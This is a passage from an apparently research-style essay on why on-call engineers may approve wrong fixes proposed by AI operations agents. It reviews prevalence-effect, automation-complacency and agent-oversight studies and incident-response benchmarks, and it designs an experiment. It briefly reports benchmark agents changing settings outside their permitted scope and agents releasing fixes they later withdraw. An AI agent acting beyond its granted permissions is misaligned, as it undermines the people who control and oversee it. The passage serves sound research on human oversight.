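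A second look is less likely to help if a person tends to miss the same target twice. According to *Errors in visual search*, people miss clearly visible targets almost entirely at random, so someone who overlooks one may well find it next time. They miss hard-to-see targets more consistently, though drawing their attention to such targets reduced these errors somewhat.

### Letting the mind wander

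Long runs of images without a target are dull, and a bored searcher may start thinking about something else. Dewis, Hout and colleagues tested this in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026), using an online search for a colored T among Ls. Of the 60 participants they analyzed, 27 had a target in 10% of their displays and 33 had one in 50%. Each person searched 1,420 displays. After a quarter of these, the researchers asked whether the person had just been thinking about the search or something else.

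People missed more targets when they reported mind wandering, especially in the low-prevalence group. The researchers then compared statistical models of how often people found the target, and the best one included mind wandering but not prevalence. By one measure, the evidence for it was 8 to 10 times stronger than for models with both, and more than 1,000 times stronger than for models without mind wandering. By a second measure, it was nearly tied with the models that included both. Dewis and colleagues therefore conclude, more moderately than their title suggests, that rarity increases misses partly through mind wandering and partly directly.

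Mind wandering may explain even less than that, because its effects don't match the usual pattern at low prevalence. In this experiment, people whose minds had wandered raised more false alarms and took longer to answer "absent", while low prevalence led to fewer false alarms and faster "absent" answers. Mind wandering could add to the misses, but it can't explain the faster answers or the drop in false alarms.

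The low-prevalence group reported more mind wandering on displays that contained a target, but not clearly more on displays without one. This is also puzzling, because participants couldn't know in advance which kind was coming, so their attention should have been equally poor on both. The difference could be chance, since each person in the low-prevalence group answered only about 35 questions about displays with a target. Or people may judge how well they were concentrating partly by whether they found the target. In that case, missing a target would make them more likely to report mind wandering, which would explain some of the link between the two. The experiment can't settle this because it didn't control when participants' minds wandered.

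### When rarity makes people report more targets

In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018), students saw 1,000 dots, ranging from very purple to very blue, and judged whether each was blue. After 200 dots, the researchers made blue dots rarer for some of the students. Those students began to call some dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Students who saw a steady share of blue dots didn't change how they judged them. The researchers called this widening of a category "prevalence-induced concept change."

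The widening occurred even when the researchers warned people that blue dots would become rarer, asked them to be consistent, or paid them for being consistent. Making blue dots more common reversed it.

In another of the seven studies, participants acted as members of an ethics board and read 240 research proposals. When clearly unethical proposals became rarer, participants rejected more of the ambiguous ones. This task is closer to approving fixes than any image search, because participants had to read a proposal and decide whether it should go ahead. However, ethics is partly a matter of opinion, unlike whether a rollback makes the orders unreadable.

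Feedback helps explain why rarity makes people stricter in some experiments and more lenient in others. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) repeated the dot task with and without feedback after each answer, and cut the share of blue dots from 50% to 10% partway through. After the drop, the 51 participants called fewer dots blue when they got feedback and more when they didn't. Their sensitivity stayed largely the same.

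Lyu and colleagues suggest that people respond to what they can observe about their own performance. Without feedback, a person notices only that they are rarely answering "blue", suspects that they are being too strict, and starts to say "blue" more readily. With feedback, the person sees their mistakes. Suppose someone misjudges 10% of blue dots and 10% of the others. In 100 dots, they will make five misses and five false alarms at 50% prevalence, but one miss and nine false alarms at 10% prevalence. If they want to make fewer mistakes, they will then say "blue" less often, even though their judgment is no worse than before.

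Feedback can also have a lasting effect. In a second experiment with rounded and bumpy shapes, people who began with feedback stayed strict after it stopped.

*The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) extended the comparison to visual search. Participants looked for a T among Ls at 80% and 20% prevalence. At the lower prevalence, the 106 who received feedback missed more targets and stopped searching sooner. The 98 who received none showed no reliable change in misses or search time, but they raised more false alarms. Caruso and colleagues found the same tendency across earlier studies, where criterion shifts were about one standard deviation larger with feedback after every trial than with no feedback. They also describe a driving study in which people missed more road hazards when hazards were rare, but only if they received feedback.

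But feedback alone can't determine which of the two effects occurs. Fleck and Mitroff gave their volunteers no feedback, and the miss rate still tripled. Neither Becker and colleagues nor Dewis and colleagues gave feedback, and both groups found more misses at low prevalence.

Perhaps people become stricter when they know that targets are rare, however they learn it. Fleck and Mitroff displayed the prevalence level before every 200 trials. In the other two experiments, each person had only one prevalence level, so they couldn't mistake a drop in targets for a change in their own judgment. This doesn't explain everything, because Levari's participants widened their category even after a warning.

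### What each cause would look like in an approver

The claim that these causes affect approvers is an inference, as are the remedies below. The example is again the order service, where rolling back to version 41 would make recent orders unreadable.

An approver who stops too soon would read the agent's summary, see that the errors began soon after a release, and approve the rollback without opening the release notes. This may be especially likely if every wrong fix so far has been obvious, because the approver will have learned that a glance is enough to spot one. The remedy is to put the decisive evidence in the summary, or to require the approver to answer a specific question, such as whether version 42 changed how the service stores orders. A compulsory wait is less promising, because the approver could spend it doing something else.

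An approver with too strict a criterion would open the notes, see the new storage format, and assume that the agent had accounted for it. This approver already has the evidence, so making doubts easier to raise would be more useful, for example with a button that asks the agent a question without rejecting the fix. Another option is to mix in known errors and give feedback on them, so that wrong fixes seem less unusual. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* examines this method for visual search.

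A short delay before the fix runs, with a cancel button, would catch some of the mistakes made by engineers who click Approve before reading and regret it a moment later, but it would add a few seconds of downtime. It wouldn't help an approver who never noticed the problem, like the people who searched realistic luggage. Hasty clicks may be less common than in the laboratory, because an engineer who approves a few fixes a week doesn't press the same key a thousand times in an hour. But engineers who approve coding assistants' requests all day could develop the habit of clicking hastily and do the same with incident fixes.

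An approver who fails to recognize the fault would read the line about compressed orders carefully but not realize that version 41 can't read those orders. Neither more time nor a second reviewer with the same gap in knowledge would help. The proposal could state the consequence ("orders placed since 01:30 will be unreadable") as well as the change, and training could show engineers what this kind of fault looks like.

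An approver whose mind has wandered would look at all the text but take in little of it. Boredom from reviewing one fix after another is unlikely on a quiet rota, but tiredness at 02:10 or messages from worried colleagues could have a similar effect. The remedy would be to reduce interruptions or pass the decision to someone who is rested.

Feedback would probably make most approvers more likely to miss bad fixes. When an approved fix works, the approver sees the errors stop and learns that accepting it was right. If the agent is usually correct, the approver gets this feedback repeatedly, much as in the experiments where feedback made people stricter about what counted as a target. Where outcomes are slow or unclear, approvers might instead start rejecting sound fixes as the agent improves. To find out which is happening, a company would need to check rejected fixes as well as approved ones.

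Approval logs alone won't show why an approver missed an error. It would help to record which evidence the approver opened before deciding, and to ask soon after a miss whether they had noticed anything wrong.

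## Does rarity also raise misses when people check messages, machines or AI work?

Rarity raised the miss rate in an experiment with email. Results from experiments with automated machines are less consistent. The main studies of people checking an AI agent's work didn't compare high and low error rates, but they found that people accept about half of an agent's hidden errors even when errors are common, so an approver could miss a wrong fix for reasons unrelated to rarity.

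### Attacks hidden in email

Labeling images for AI systems that detect rare events is still close to visual search. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports the usual prevalence effect in this task, both in individual labelers and in the pooled answers of groups.

Checking email is closer to an approver's work because it involves reading. Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, gave participants simulated clerical work with messages that contained sensitive personal information. Each participant handled 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were cyberattacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed when they made up 1% of the emails. Accuracy fell logarithmically as attacks became rarer, and detection in the phone game Airport Scanner followed the same pattern.

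Because everyone handled 300 emails, participants met 3, 15 or 60 attacks depending on the rate. Those at 20% had twenty times as many chances to learn what an attack looks like as those at 1%, and this may explain part of the difference. Approvers would have the same handicap, but it matters whether people lack practice or simply don't expect an attack. Training can supply practice without changing what arrives in the queue, whereas a low expectation of attacks may last for as long as attacks are rare. (Simulated phishing emails change both.)

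Sawyer and Hancock use the term "prevalence paradox" for their result that the more attacks a filter blocks, the more likely a person is to miss any given attack that gets through. A higher miss rate doesn't necessarily mean more total damage, because fewer attacks reach the person. If a filter cuts the attacks from 60 to 3, at most 3 can succeed. Without the filter, the person would have to stop 57 of the 60, or 95%, to keep the number that succeed down to 3.

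### Watching a machine that seldom fails

The email experiment varied how often attacks came, but its participants, unlike approvers, weren't judging the work of a machine with a track record. Researchers use the term "automation complacency" when people monitor a machine less closely because it has been reliable. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, describe their results as the first empirical evidence of how it affects performance.

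Forty people completed four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer. They did a tracking task and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for malfunctions. Participants had to catch any malfunctions the routine missed. The share it detected stayed high, stayed low, or switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people whose routine had changing reliability.

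Parasuraman and colleagues report a difference between constant and changing reliability, and the constant condition included a routine that failed often. The result is therefore better evidence for complacency about predictable machines than for complacency about machines that rarely fail.

The effect also disappeared when monitoring was the only task, and people caught failures very efficiently regardless of the routine's reliability. That would reassure an approver who could give a proposal undivided attention, but during an incident the engineer is probably also watching graphs and answering colleagues.

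The routine failed many times within a few hours, while a real machine might run for months without a failure. Molloy and Parasuraman tested a single failure in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996). One group did a tracking task, managed fuel and monitored engines at the same time, another only monitored the engines, and a third did a simple visual vigilance task. People doing all three flight tasks were worse at catching the one automation failure than at catching engine malfunctions when they had manual control. More of them caught the failure if it came in the first ten minutes of a 30-minute session than in the last ten. The simple vigilance task produced the same decline, but people who only monitored the engines did equally well early and late.

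This answers the objection, because people missed the failure even though it was the only one. It doesn't show that people are more likely to miss failures when they are rarer, since the experiment had no condition in which the automation failed often. People who met the failure late had seen a longer unbroken run of successes, but they had also been working longer, so either could explain the decline.

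*Near-Perfect Automation* (Foroughi, Devlin and colleagues, 2023) also tested people with machines that rarely erred. Seventy-three people supervised three automated search feeds for 40 minutes, during which the automation made two mistakes. It overlooked one target, which 34% of participants noticed, and reported one that wasn't there, which 67% noticed. Unlike an overlooked target, a false report gives people something to check. A wrong fix can resemble either mistake. An approver can examine a proposal to restart the wrong service, but if a proposal leaves out a necessary database change, nothing in it prompts the approver to think of databases.

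Trust in the automation fell among participants who noticed its mistakes and rose among those who didn't, presumably because an unnoticed mistake looks like another success. An approver who accepts the rollback in the order-service example might likewise trust the agent more until customers ask about their missing orders. That is an inference, and this study also had no comparison with automation that failed often.

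An earlier experiment did compare failure rates. In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019) had 96 people monitor three automated displays that were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable. Participants' ability to detect failures stayed mostly the same across the displays, but a heavier workload made it worse.

However, each person watched all three displays at once. Eye tracking showed that they divided their attention about equally, and Foroughi and colleagues conclude that people form one level of trust in the whole system. If so, every participant was responding to the same overall failure rate, and the experiment doesn't show what would happen if that rate fell. It does suggest that if a company's agent is excellent at restarts but poor at rollbacks, approvers might check both equally, and so check the rollbacks too little.

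This seems to conflict with Airport Scanner, where players found common items but missed rare ones. Both results may hold if people can divide their attention evenly between displays and still be slow to recognize an unfamiliar kind of error. If so, an approver would review every proposal with the same care but overlook very rare types of fault.

### Accepting or rejecting a machine's advice

Approvers respond to a specific recommendation rather than watch a display for trouble. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, used a task that resembles incident response. Participants supervised a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. When an alarm went off, a clock started and an automated aid diagnosed the fault. The most capable version of the aid also listed the repair steps and carried them out if the participant confirmed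 them. This is close to what Google calls L2, in which the agent acts only after a person approves.

Participants could verify most diagnoses by opening two to four system readings, but many didn't. Manzey and colleagues cite two earlier studies with the same kind of aid, in which 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. Most of those who followed it hadn't checked it properly. Among people who opened all the necessary readings, only a minority followed it.

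These studies come close to varying rarity by comparing people who had seen the aid fail, for example during training, with people who had not. Those who had never seen it fail were more inclined to accept its diagnoses without proper checks. In their own work, Manzey and colleagues found that a failure changed people's behavior more than a run of successes did. A single bad experience might therefore affect behavior more than an agent's average error rate. But the studies compare some failures with none, so they don't show how much difference there is between a 1% and a 10% error rate.

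Manzey and colleagues also distinguish three ways people follow wrong advice. A person may not open the evidence, may open it and discount it, or may look at it without taking it in. These closely match what the approvers in the previous section did when they stopped too soon, assumed that the agent had accounted for the new storage format, or read about the format inattentively.

*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) reports the closest human experiment to approving fixes at different error rates. On each of 120 simulated missions, 193 students and local residents chose between two uncrewed vehicles. Software recommended one as Plan A, and participants had 60 seconds to accept it or switch to Plan B. After each mission, they learned whether they had chosen correctly. The software was 65% reliable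 for some participants and 90% reliable for others. One display showed the software's scores for each vehicle, and a more detailed one also showed how the software had calculated them.

Overall, participants rejected wrong plans about as often at both levels of reliability. With the more detailed display, though, they rejected 76% of wrong plans when the software was 65% reliable and only 65% when it was 90% reliable, which means the miss rate rose from 24% to 35%. With the simpler display, reliability made no clear difference. Participants trusted the more reliable software more and reached correct decisions faster, in 14.3 seconds on average rather than 17.2.

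The 11-point rise is weak evidence. The reported p-value of .02 is for a one-sided test, and the usual two-sided test would give about .04. The difference between the two displays wasn't statistically significant either, so we can't conclude that the extra detail caused the rise. But the flat overall result is weak evidence too. If participants had followed the curve from the founding baggage experiment, a fall in the error rate from 35% to 10% would have added only about 7 points to their miss rate. The experiment could easily have failed to detect that, because each person using the more reliable software saw fewer than 12 wrong plans. (Some of the software's errors were in its supporting figures and left the recommended plan correct.)

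Gegoff and colleagues describe an earlier experiment, using a simulated swarm of vehicles, that had a clearer result. People accepted more wrong advice, and accepted more advice without checking it, when the automation was 90% reliable than when it was 70% reliable. Neither experiment tested an error rate below 10%, so an agent that is wrong once in a hundred proposals is well outside the range they cover.

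### How much should checking fall when errors are rare?

A person who checks less when errors are rare may be making a sensible choice. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates how long someone should spend checking an AI's drafts to waste as little time as possible, including time lost later to undetected errors.

Let q be the share of drafts that contain an error, and κ the average number of minutes it takes to find an error that is there. An error costs R minutes to repair if the reviewer finds it and c minutes if it gets through. Lijo assumes that the chance of overlooking an error shrinks exponentially with the checking time V:

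miss rate = e^(−V/κ)

One more minute of checking is worthwhile as long as it saves more than a minute on average. The expected saving is q(c − R)e^(−V/κ)/κ. Setting this equal to 1 gives the best stopping point:

miss rate = q†/q, where q† = κ/(c − R)

So when errors become half as common, the best miss rate doubles. Once q falls to q† or below, it is best not to check at all.

In Lijo's example, an error takes 5 minutes to find, 10 minutes to repair and 600 minutes to deal with if it gets through, so q† is about 0.85%. The table applies these figures to the three attack rates from the email experiment and to one lower rate.

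| Share of drafts with an error | Best checking time per draft | Errors missed | Errors that get through per 1,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 minutes | 4% | 8.5 |
| 5% | 8.9 minutes | 17% | 8.5 |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 85% | 8.5 |
| 0.5% | none | 100% | 5 |

This reviewer's miss rate rises from 4% to 85% without any lapse in attention. So if a company's approvers miss a larger share of wrong fixes as its agent improves, the company can't assume they have become careless.

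The harm an error does matters much more. If an error that gets through loses 6,000 minutes rather than 600, the best response to a 1% error rate is to check for about 12 minutes and miss only 8% of errors. Even by this standard, an approver is making a mistake if they spend equally little time on a harmless restart and on a rollback that could lose customers' orders. An outage is a reason to check for less time, because checking then prolongs the downtime.

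Real reviewers don't see these numbers. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025) summarizes earlier research on automated diagnosis, which found that people rely on automation more as it becomes more reliable, but by less than the improvement warrants. By that account, people tend to check reliable machines too much. This could be true on average even if they check the most dangerous recommendations too little.

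Lijo also tested the effect of misinforming a reviewer about the error rate, using AI models as both the drafters and the reviewers. Each brief contained nine figures that the reviewer could check against company filings. When Lijo told the reviewer that the drafter made a tenth as many errors as it did, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. AI models may not behave like people here, but the radiologists also searched X-rays more briefly when they expected few abnormalities.

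### People checking an AI agent's work

None of the human experiments above used a modern AI agent, which can produce a long and persuasive piece of work in a few minutes. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 programmers to complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had an error that the automated checks caught in two, and had a "silent defect" that the checks didn't catch in the other two. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

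In one task, code that was supposed to total a customer's charges ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't reveal the error, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. In four other cases, they recognized the defect but failed to repair it. An approver only has to reject a wrong fix, not repair it, so the fairest comparison is with the 39 defects (55%) that participants didn't recognize. Participants were usually confident in the code even after failing to resolve a defect, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of 43 cases.

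Participants went beyond the required checks in 65 of the 71 cases, but in 23 cases they did only something generic, such as asking the agent to check its own work. In five cases they tested for a different problem, and in another five they produced evidence of the defect but misread it. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Making people spend longer wouldn't necessarily help, though, because finding and repairing a defect itself takes time.

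Rarity can't explain these misses, because the agent's code was defective in four of every six tasks. Volunteers in the original baggage experiment missed only 7% of tools when tools appeared often. If approvers' miss rate for common errors is closer to the programmers', they could miss a large share of wrong fixes however often the agent is wrong.

One result does hint at how rarity might increase misses. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. If a failure makes people careful only until the next success, approvers of a very reliable agent would nearly always be in their less careful state. If errors occur independently, half of all wrong fixes would come straight after another wrong one at a 50% error rate, but only one in a hundred would at a 1% error rate.

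But the 11 tasks came from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive rather than conclusive. Across all silent defects, participants resolved 39% of those that came before a visible failure and 40% of those that came after. They improved from 10 of 36 in the first round to 18 of 35 in the second, after seeing their first-round results. Feedback about missed defects may have had a longer-lasting effect than a failed check, although participants had also had more practice by then.

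Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied people checking a web-browsing agent's answers in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. In the last of their three studies, 12 employees of a large technology company each judged eight answers, half of which were wrong. They used either a standard record of the agent's steps or a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions.

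The published percentages work out to 11 of 24 wrong answers accepted with each display, so participants caught no more errors with the new one. When they accepted a wrong answer, however, the new display raised their average confidence from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7. In the second study, which tested three other displays, participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. The order-service rollback could mislead an approver in the same way, because linking new errors to a recent release is good reasoning.

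Biro and colleagues (2025) planted errors in AI-drafted messages and had physicians review them. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* that the physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors. That is mildly encouraging for approvers, who may also need to notice a missing fact. The AI reviewers that Fox and colleagues tested, by contrast, did little better than chance on omissions. But the physician result compares kinds of error, so it doesn't show whether physicians would miss more errors if errors became rarer.

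Data from ordinary code review can't answer the question either. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) cites some studies in which reviewers accepted agents' changes less often than people's, and others in which they accepted some agents' changes more often. An acceptance rate is weak evidence about misses unless someone also establishes which accepted changes were wrong.

No published experiment appears to have varied how often an AI operations agent is wrong and counted how many of its wrong fixes on-call engineers approve.

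### Four other reasons to approve a wrong fix

An engineer who approves a wrong fix from an agent that is usually right may have missed the error because such errors are rare. Trust in the agent, habituation, a lack of skill or the plausibility of the error could also explain the approval.

Trust is the hardest of these to separate from rarity, because people tend to trust a machine that is rarely wrong. But a product announcement, a confident tone or a respected brand could also raise trust without any change in the error rate. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), reviewers said they were less willing to accept AI-written code changes without further explanation than human-written ones, even when the automated checks had passed. This held for all eight types of change in the survey, and the researchers found no evidence that it depended on experience. These are self-reports, but if approvers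 feel the same way, their distrust could offset some of the effect of rarity.

An error can also be hard to spot however common it is. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants resolved 8% of the silent defects in one task and 75% in another, although such defects were equally common in both. That gap is nearly three times the 23-point rise in the miss rate in the original baggage experiment. Developers will probably find and remove an agent's obvious errors first, so the remaining errors will be both rarer and more convincing. A company that compared miss rates before and after an upgrade couldn't tell how much of any increase came from rarity and how much from plausibility.

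Habituation is a weakening response to something repeated, in this case the request for approval. It depends on how many requests an engineer gets rather than on how many are wrong. An engineer who gets 100 requests a day might approve them without checking even if ten are bad. *3100 Opinions* cites research that describes code reviewers becoming less vigilant and rubber-stamping more.

But people don't always check less as requests accumulate. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, had participants verify an automated process in a simulated chemical plant while they did two other tasks. The automation made 144 decisions in about 48 minutes and never failed. Participants who worked alone still fully checked about 112 of them, and they checked slightly more towards the end. Since there were no failures, the experiment can't show how well they would have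 caught one. It also lasted less than an hour, and participants were told the automation was imperfect, so it doesn't rule out habituation over months of approvals.

Lack of skill would cause misses even if half of the fixes were wrong. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, beginners resolved 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. These figures are rough because the experiment included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, which suggests that knowledge of the code helps, rather than knowledge of the tool. If wrong fixes are rare, engineers could also lose skill over time through lack of practice.

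### An experiment that would isolate rarity

To measure how much rarity matters, researchers would need to vary the share of wrong fixes and keep everything else the same. The obvious design takes too long, because at a prevalence of 1%, each engineer would have to review 1,000 proposals to judge ten wrong fixes. At two minutes per proposal, that is more than 33 hours of work.

In a shorter design, on-call engineers would each judge 50 simulated proposals, which would take about 100 minutes. The last proposal would be the same wrong fix for everyone, a rollback that makes recent orders unreadable. Engineers would be randomly split into two groups, one that saw no other wrong fixes and one that saw 24 among the earlier proposals. The study would compare the share of each group that approved the rollback.

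Everyone would judge the same rollback, so a difference between the groups couldn't come from one error being more plausible than another. Both groups would see the same number of requests, which would keep habituation equal, and random assignment would balance skill. The group with 25 wrong fixes would still get more practice at rejecting fixes. To limit this, both groups could train on the same examples beforehand, and the earlier wrong fixes could involve faults unrelated to databases.

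The experiment would need about 93 engineers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference if 30% approved the critical fix when wrong fixes were common and 50% did when they were rare. The researchers should also show both groups the same few correct but odd-looking fixes near the end. If engineers who had seen many wrong fixes rejected these correct ones too, they would have become more suspicious without becoming better at telling correct fixes from wrong ones.

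Trust would still differ between the groups, because one would have watched the agent fail 24 times. A third group could help separate trust from rarity. Its proposals would come from two clearly labeled agents, one responsible for all 24 earlier errors and the other with a perfect record until it proposed the final rollback. If these engineers scrutinized the rollback as closely as the group that had seen one agent fail often, meeting many wrong fixes would be enough to keep people alert. If they approved it as readily as the group that had seen no errors, the individual agent's record would matter more. The finding that people trust a set of displays as a whole suggests the first outcome.

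Reviewing fifty proposals in under two hours is very different from working a quiet rota, where days can pass between incidents. A slower version could send each engineer one simulated proposal a day for ten weeks, in the middle of other work. It would be harder to run but much closer to the conditions in which approvers see wrong fixes.

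## How often are AI fixes wrong, and how many would get past an approver?

Wrong fixes are probably rare when an agent handles a familiar fault and common when the fault is new, so the low-prevalence effect would apply only to fixes for familiar faults. Approvers may miss a larger share of wrong fixes when they are rare, but still let fewer through because there are fewer to miss. Some of these misses may be worth accepting, since catching more wrong fixes usually means delaying more correct ones.

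### How often agents fail hard tests

Nobody appears to have published how often the AI-proposed fixes that on-call engineers review are wrong. The closest public figures come from benchmarks, in which researchers break a test system on purpose and count how often an agent repairs it.

In *SREGym*, Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 90 problems, from a wrong network port to a failing disk. Each agent had 30 minutes to diagnose and repair a running system, and a program then checked whether the fault was gone and the system was healthy. Success rates ranged from 40.4% to 78.5%, depending on the agent and the AI model behind it.

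These rates count a failure as repaired even if the agent's first attempts didn't work. The best performer, an operations agent called Stratus running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, can undo a repair that doesn't help and try another. It averaged 1.9 attempts after a correct diagnosis and 3.8 after a wrong one, or about 2.6 per failure overall. Since it repaired 78.5% of the failures, only about 30% of its attempts completed a repair. An approver who had to authorize each attempt would have seen mostly wrong fixes, although some may have been useful first steps.

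Agents that diagnosed a failure correctly still didn't repair it in 11–32% of cases, while agents that diagnosed it wrongly repaired it in 22–62%. The latter sometimes matched a symptom to a standard action that happened to work, and sometimes noticed that the failure persisted and tried something else. An approver who judges a fix only by the agent's explanation would therefore approve some wrong fixes and reject some that would have worked.

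*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) applied a stricter standard to 20 tasks. A repair passed only if the service kept working under continued traffic and the change survived a restart or a repeat of the fault's trigger. The agent also had to leave protected data intact and change nothing outside the task's permitted scope. The best configuration, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at a high reasoning setting, passed 64.3% of the time. Across ten models and all their reasoning settings, 35% of 3,000 trials passed.

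The extra checks caught many repairs that would have looked fine to someone watching the alert clear. In 782 of the 1,948 failed trials, the repair was in place when the agent finished but didn't survive a restart or the next trigger. In 448, the agent changed a setting it had no permission to change. Among the eight models with five reasoning settings, giving the models more time to reason raised the pass rate only slightly, from 39% at the lowest setting to 44% at the highest.

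The lowest success rates come from *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026), in which agents were in charge of an application for 90 minutes while about six faults were active at a time. No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults before they expired. The agents mostly reported problems without trying to repair them, so this figure doesn't show how often their fixes were wrong. The researchers describe the schedule as a stress test, not a typical hour of production. With five faults per run instead of about sixty, one agent correctly grouped the alerts, found the cause and repaired the fault in 16.7% of cases, compared with none on the full schedule.

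### Why everyday proposals are probably better

Benchmarks probably overstate how often routine proposals are wrong. Researchers choose hard problems because easy ones can't show which agent is better, and Fu and colleagues designed their tasks around weaknesses they had found in leading models. Benchmarks also count each problem equally, whereas in real operations the same few faults recur. An agent that handles a common fault well gets credit for it once in a benchmark but may fix it perhaps hundreds of times in a year of on-call work.

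SREGym gives some idea of how much it matters whether a fault is familiar. Stratus repaired 83% of failures on 34 problems from older benchmarks, but 59% on 13 problems with new kinds of failure. For OpenAI's Codex, the rate fell from 67% to 41%. Anthropic's Claude Code repaired 72% of the older problems and 74% of the new ones, even though it correctly diagnosed only 38% of the new ones. With only 13 new problems, the differences between agents are imprecise, but the results suggest that an agent's explanation is less reliable when the fault is unfamiliar, even if its fix still works.

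Some benchmark failures would also never reach an approver as wrong fixes. In 317 of the failed trials in Incident-Arena, the agent ran out of time or steps without declaring the repair finished. In 340, it had made every change in the reference solution but stopped before the service recovered, often with damaged or backlogged data still to clean up. An approver would have been right to approve those changes.

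AI models improve quickly, and newer ones have already replaced those that Clark and colleagues tested, so the study's figures are a better guide to which faults are hard than to how often a current agent makes mistakes.

Engineers also get repairs wrong, so rejecting an agent's fix doesn't guarantee a better one. Fu and colleagues cite DBA-Bench, a benchmark of hard problems on live databases. Human database administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the problems, failing on about one in fifteen, and the best automated system repaired 17.9%.

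### What companies report about their own agents

The most favorable deployment figures come from *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) by Malik, who works on Microsoft's cloud network. Malik reports that a group of agents resolves more than 90% of incidents with well-understood causes without human help, and that fewer than 5% of cases involve an unnecessary repair. None of those repairs affected customers.

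These figures suggest that wrong fixes can be rare for familiar faults, but they don't give a wrong-fix rate. The 5% counts only actions taken when nothing was wrong, not wrong repairs to real faults. The remaining incidents, up to 10%, could include wrong fixes or cases the agents correctly handed to an engineer. Malik gives no counts, and novel failures still go to people.

Other companies report how often their agents find the right cause. *OpsAgent* (2025) reports that an agent at Lenovo processed 10,492 incidents in 53 days and diagnosed 84% of them correctly, which leaves about 31 wrong diagnoses a day. *From General Agents to RCA Experts* (2026) describes tests on one company's production data, in which the agent's top-ranked cause was right 74% of the time with specially adapted software around the model and 24% without it. In one incident, an engineer worked through the agent's suggestions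 in order and found the first two wrong and the third right.

A correct diagnosis doesn't always lead to a working fix, so the success rate for one can't be used as the rate for the other. If Lenovo's agent, with its 84% success rate at diagnosis, turned diagnoses into repairs as well as the agents in SREGym did, between 61% and 85% of incidents would get a working repair. This estimate uses rates from test systems, but it shows that wrong fixes may not be rare even when most diagnoses are right.

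Many published figures measure coverage, volume or satisfaction rather than how often the AI is wrong. AWS reports that 86% of tickets across nine Amazon Ads teams received an automated analysis. *How we build and use Azure SRE Agent with agentic workflows* (AbdulAziz, 2026) reports that Microsoft's agent handled more than 35,000 incidents on its own in nine months, and that 89% of one team's responses to its analyses were positive. An engineer who misses an error in an analysis may well respond positively to it, so the share of positive responses doesn't measure how many errors there were. Google's AI Operator has worked on thousands of incidents, but Papapanagiotou and colleagues give no overall error rate. They do describe a strict test for the agent's fixes, in which a proposed rollback counts as correct only if it exactly matches an expert-verified answer, down to the program and version.

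Better evidence may not exist yet. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, examined 22 operations systems built on language models. Fourteen only give advice, six investigate but can't change anything, and two can act on a running system. Neither of the two has been tested in a controlled comparison of outcomes in production.

### Rare for restarts, common for new faults

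Reports from individual teams also suggest a difference between familiar and new faults. The Amazon team that D'Antonio and Xie followed accepted most of its agent's suggestions for improving written procedures. But when an incident had an entirely new cause, the agent gave mostly generic and sometimes irrelevant advice. In one case, an internal software library caused a fault that no documentation covered. The agent retrieved a loosely related guide to dependency problems, and the on-call engineer solved the incident by intuition.

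*Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026) describes eight database incidents over ten days. The agent eventually found the right answer every time, but it often announced a cause and released a fix that it then had to withdraw. Six incidents involved the part of the system that handled locking and kept transactions consistent, so they may be harder than most.

Wrong fixes are therefore plausibly rare for familiar faults with a standard remedy, such as restarting a program that has run out of memory. There's no good evidence that they are rare for new, complex or overlapping faults, where an agent may be wrong more often than not.

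A company-wide average error rate would hide this difference. In an invented example, 90 of every 100 proposals concern familiar faults and 1% of those are wrong, while the other ten concern new faults and 40% of those are wrong. The average error rate is 4.9%, but about four out of five wrong fixes come from the ten new faults. An approver with this mix would do better to check whether the agent has seen the fault before than to rely on the average.

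Companies may also stop requiring approval for the safest fixes. At Google, a person approves each of an agent's fixes at first, and the agent can act alone on well-defined faults only after a sustained record of success. The fixes it almost never gets wrong are therefore the first to stop needing approval. Approvers would then encounter rare errors mainly in critical operations, which still need approval, and while an agent is reliable but hasn't yet proved it. If a company requires approval for every fix, as Microsoft's agent does by default, approvers would review many more routine proposals.

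### How many wrong fixes would get through?

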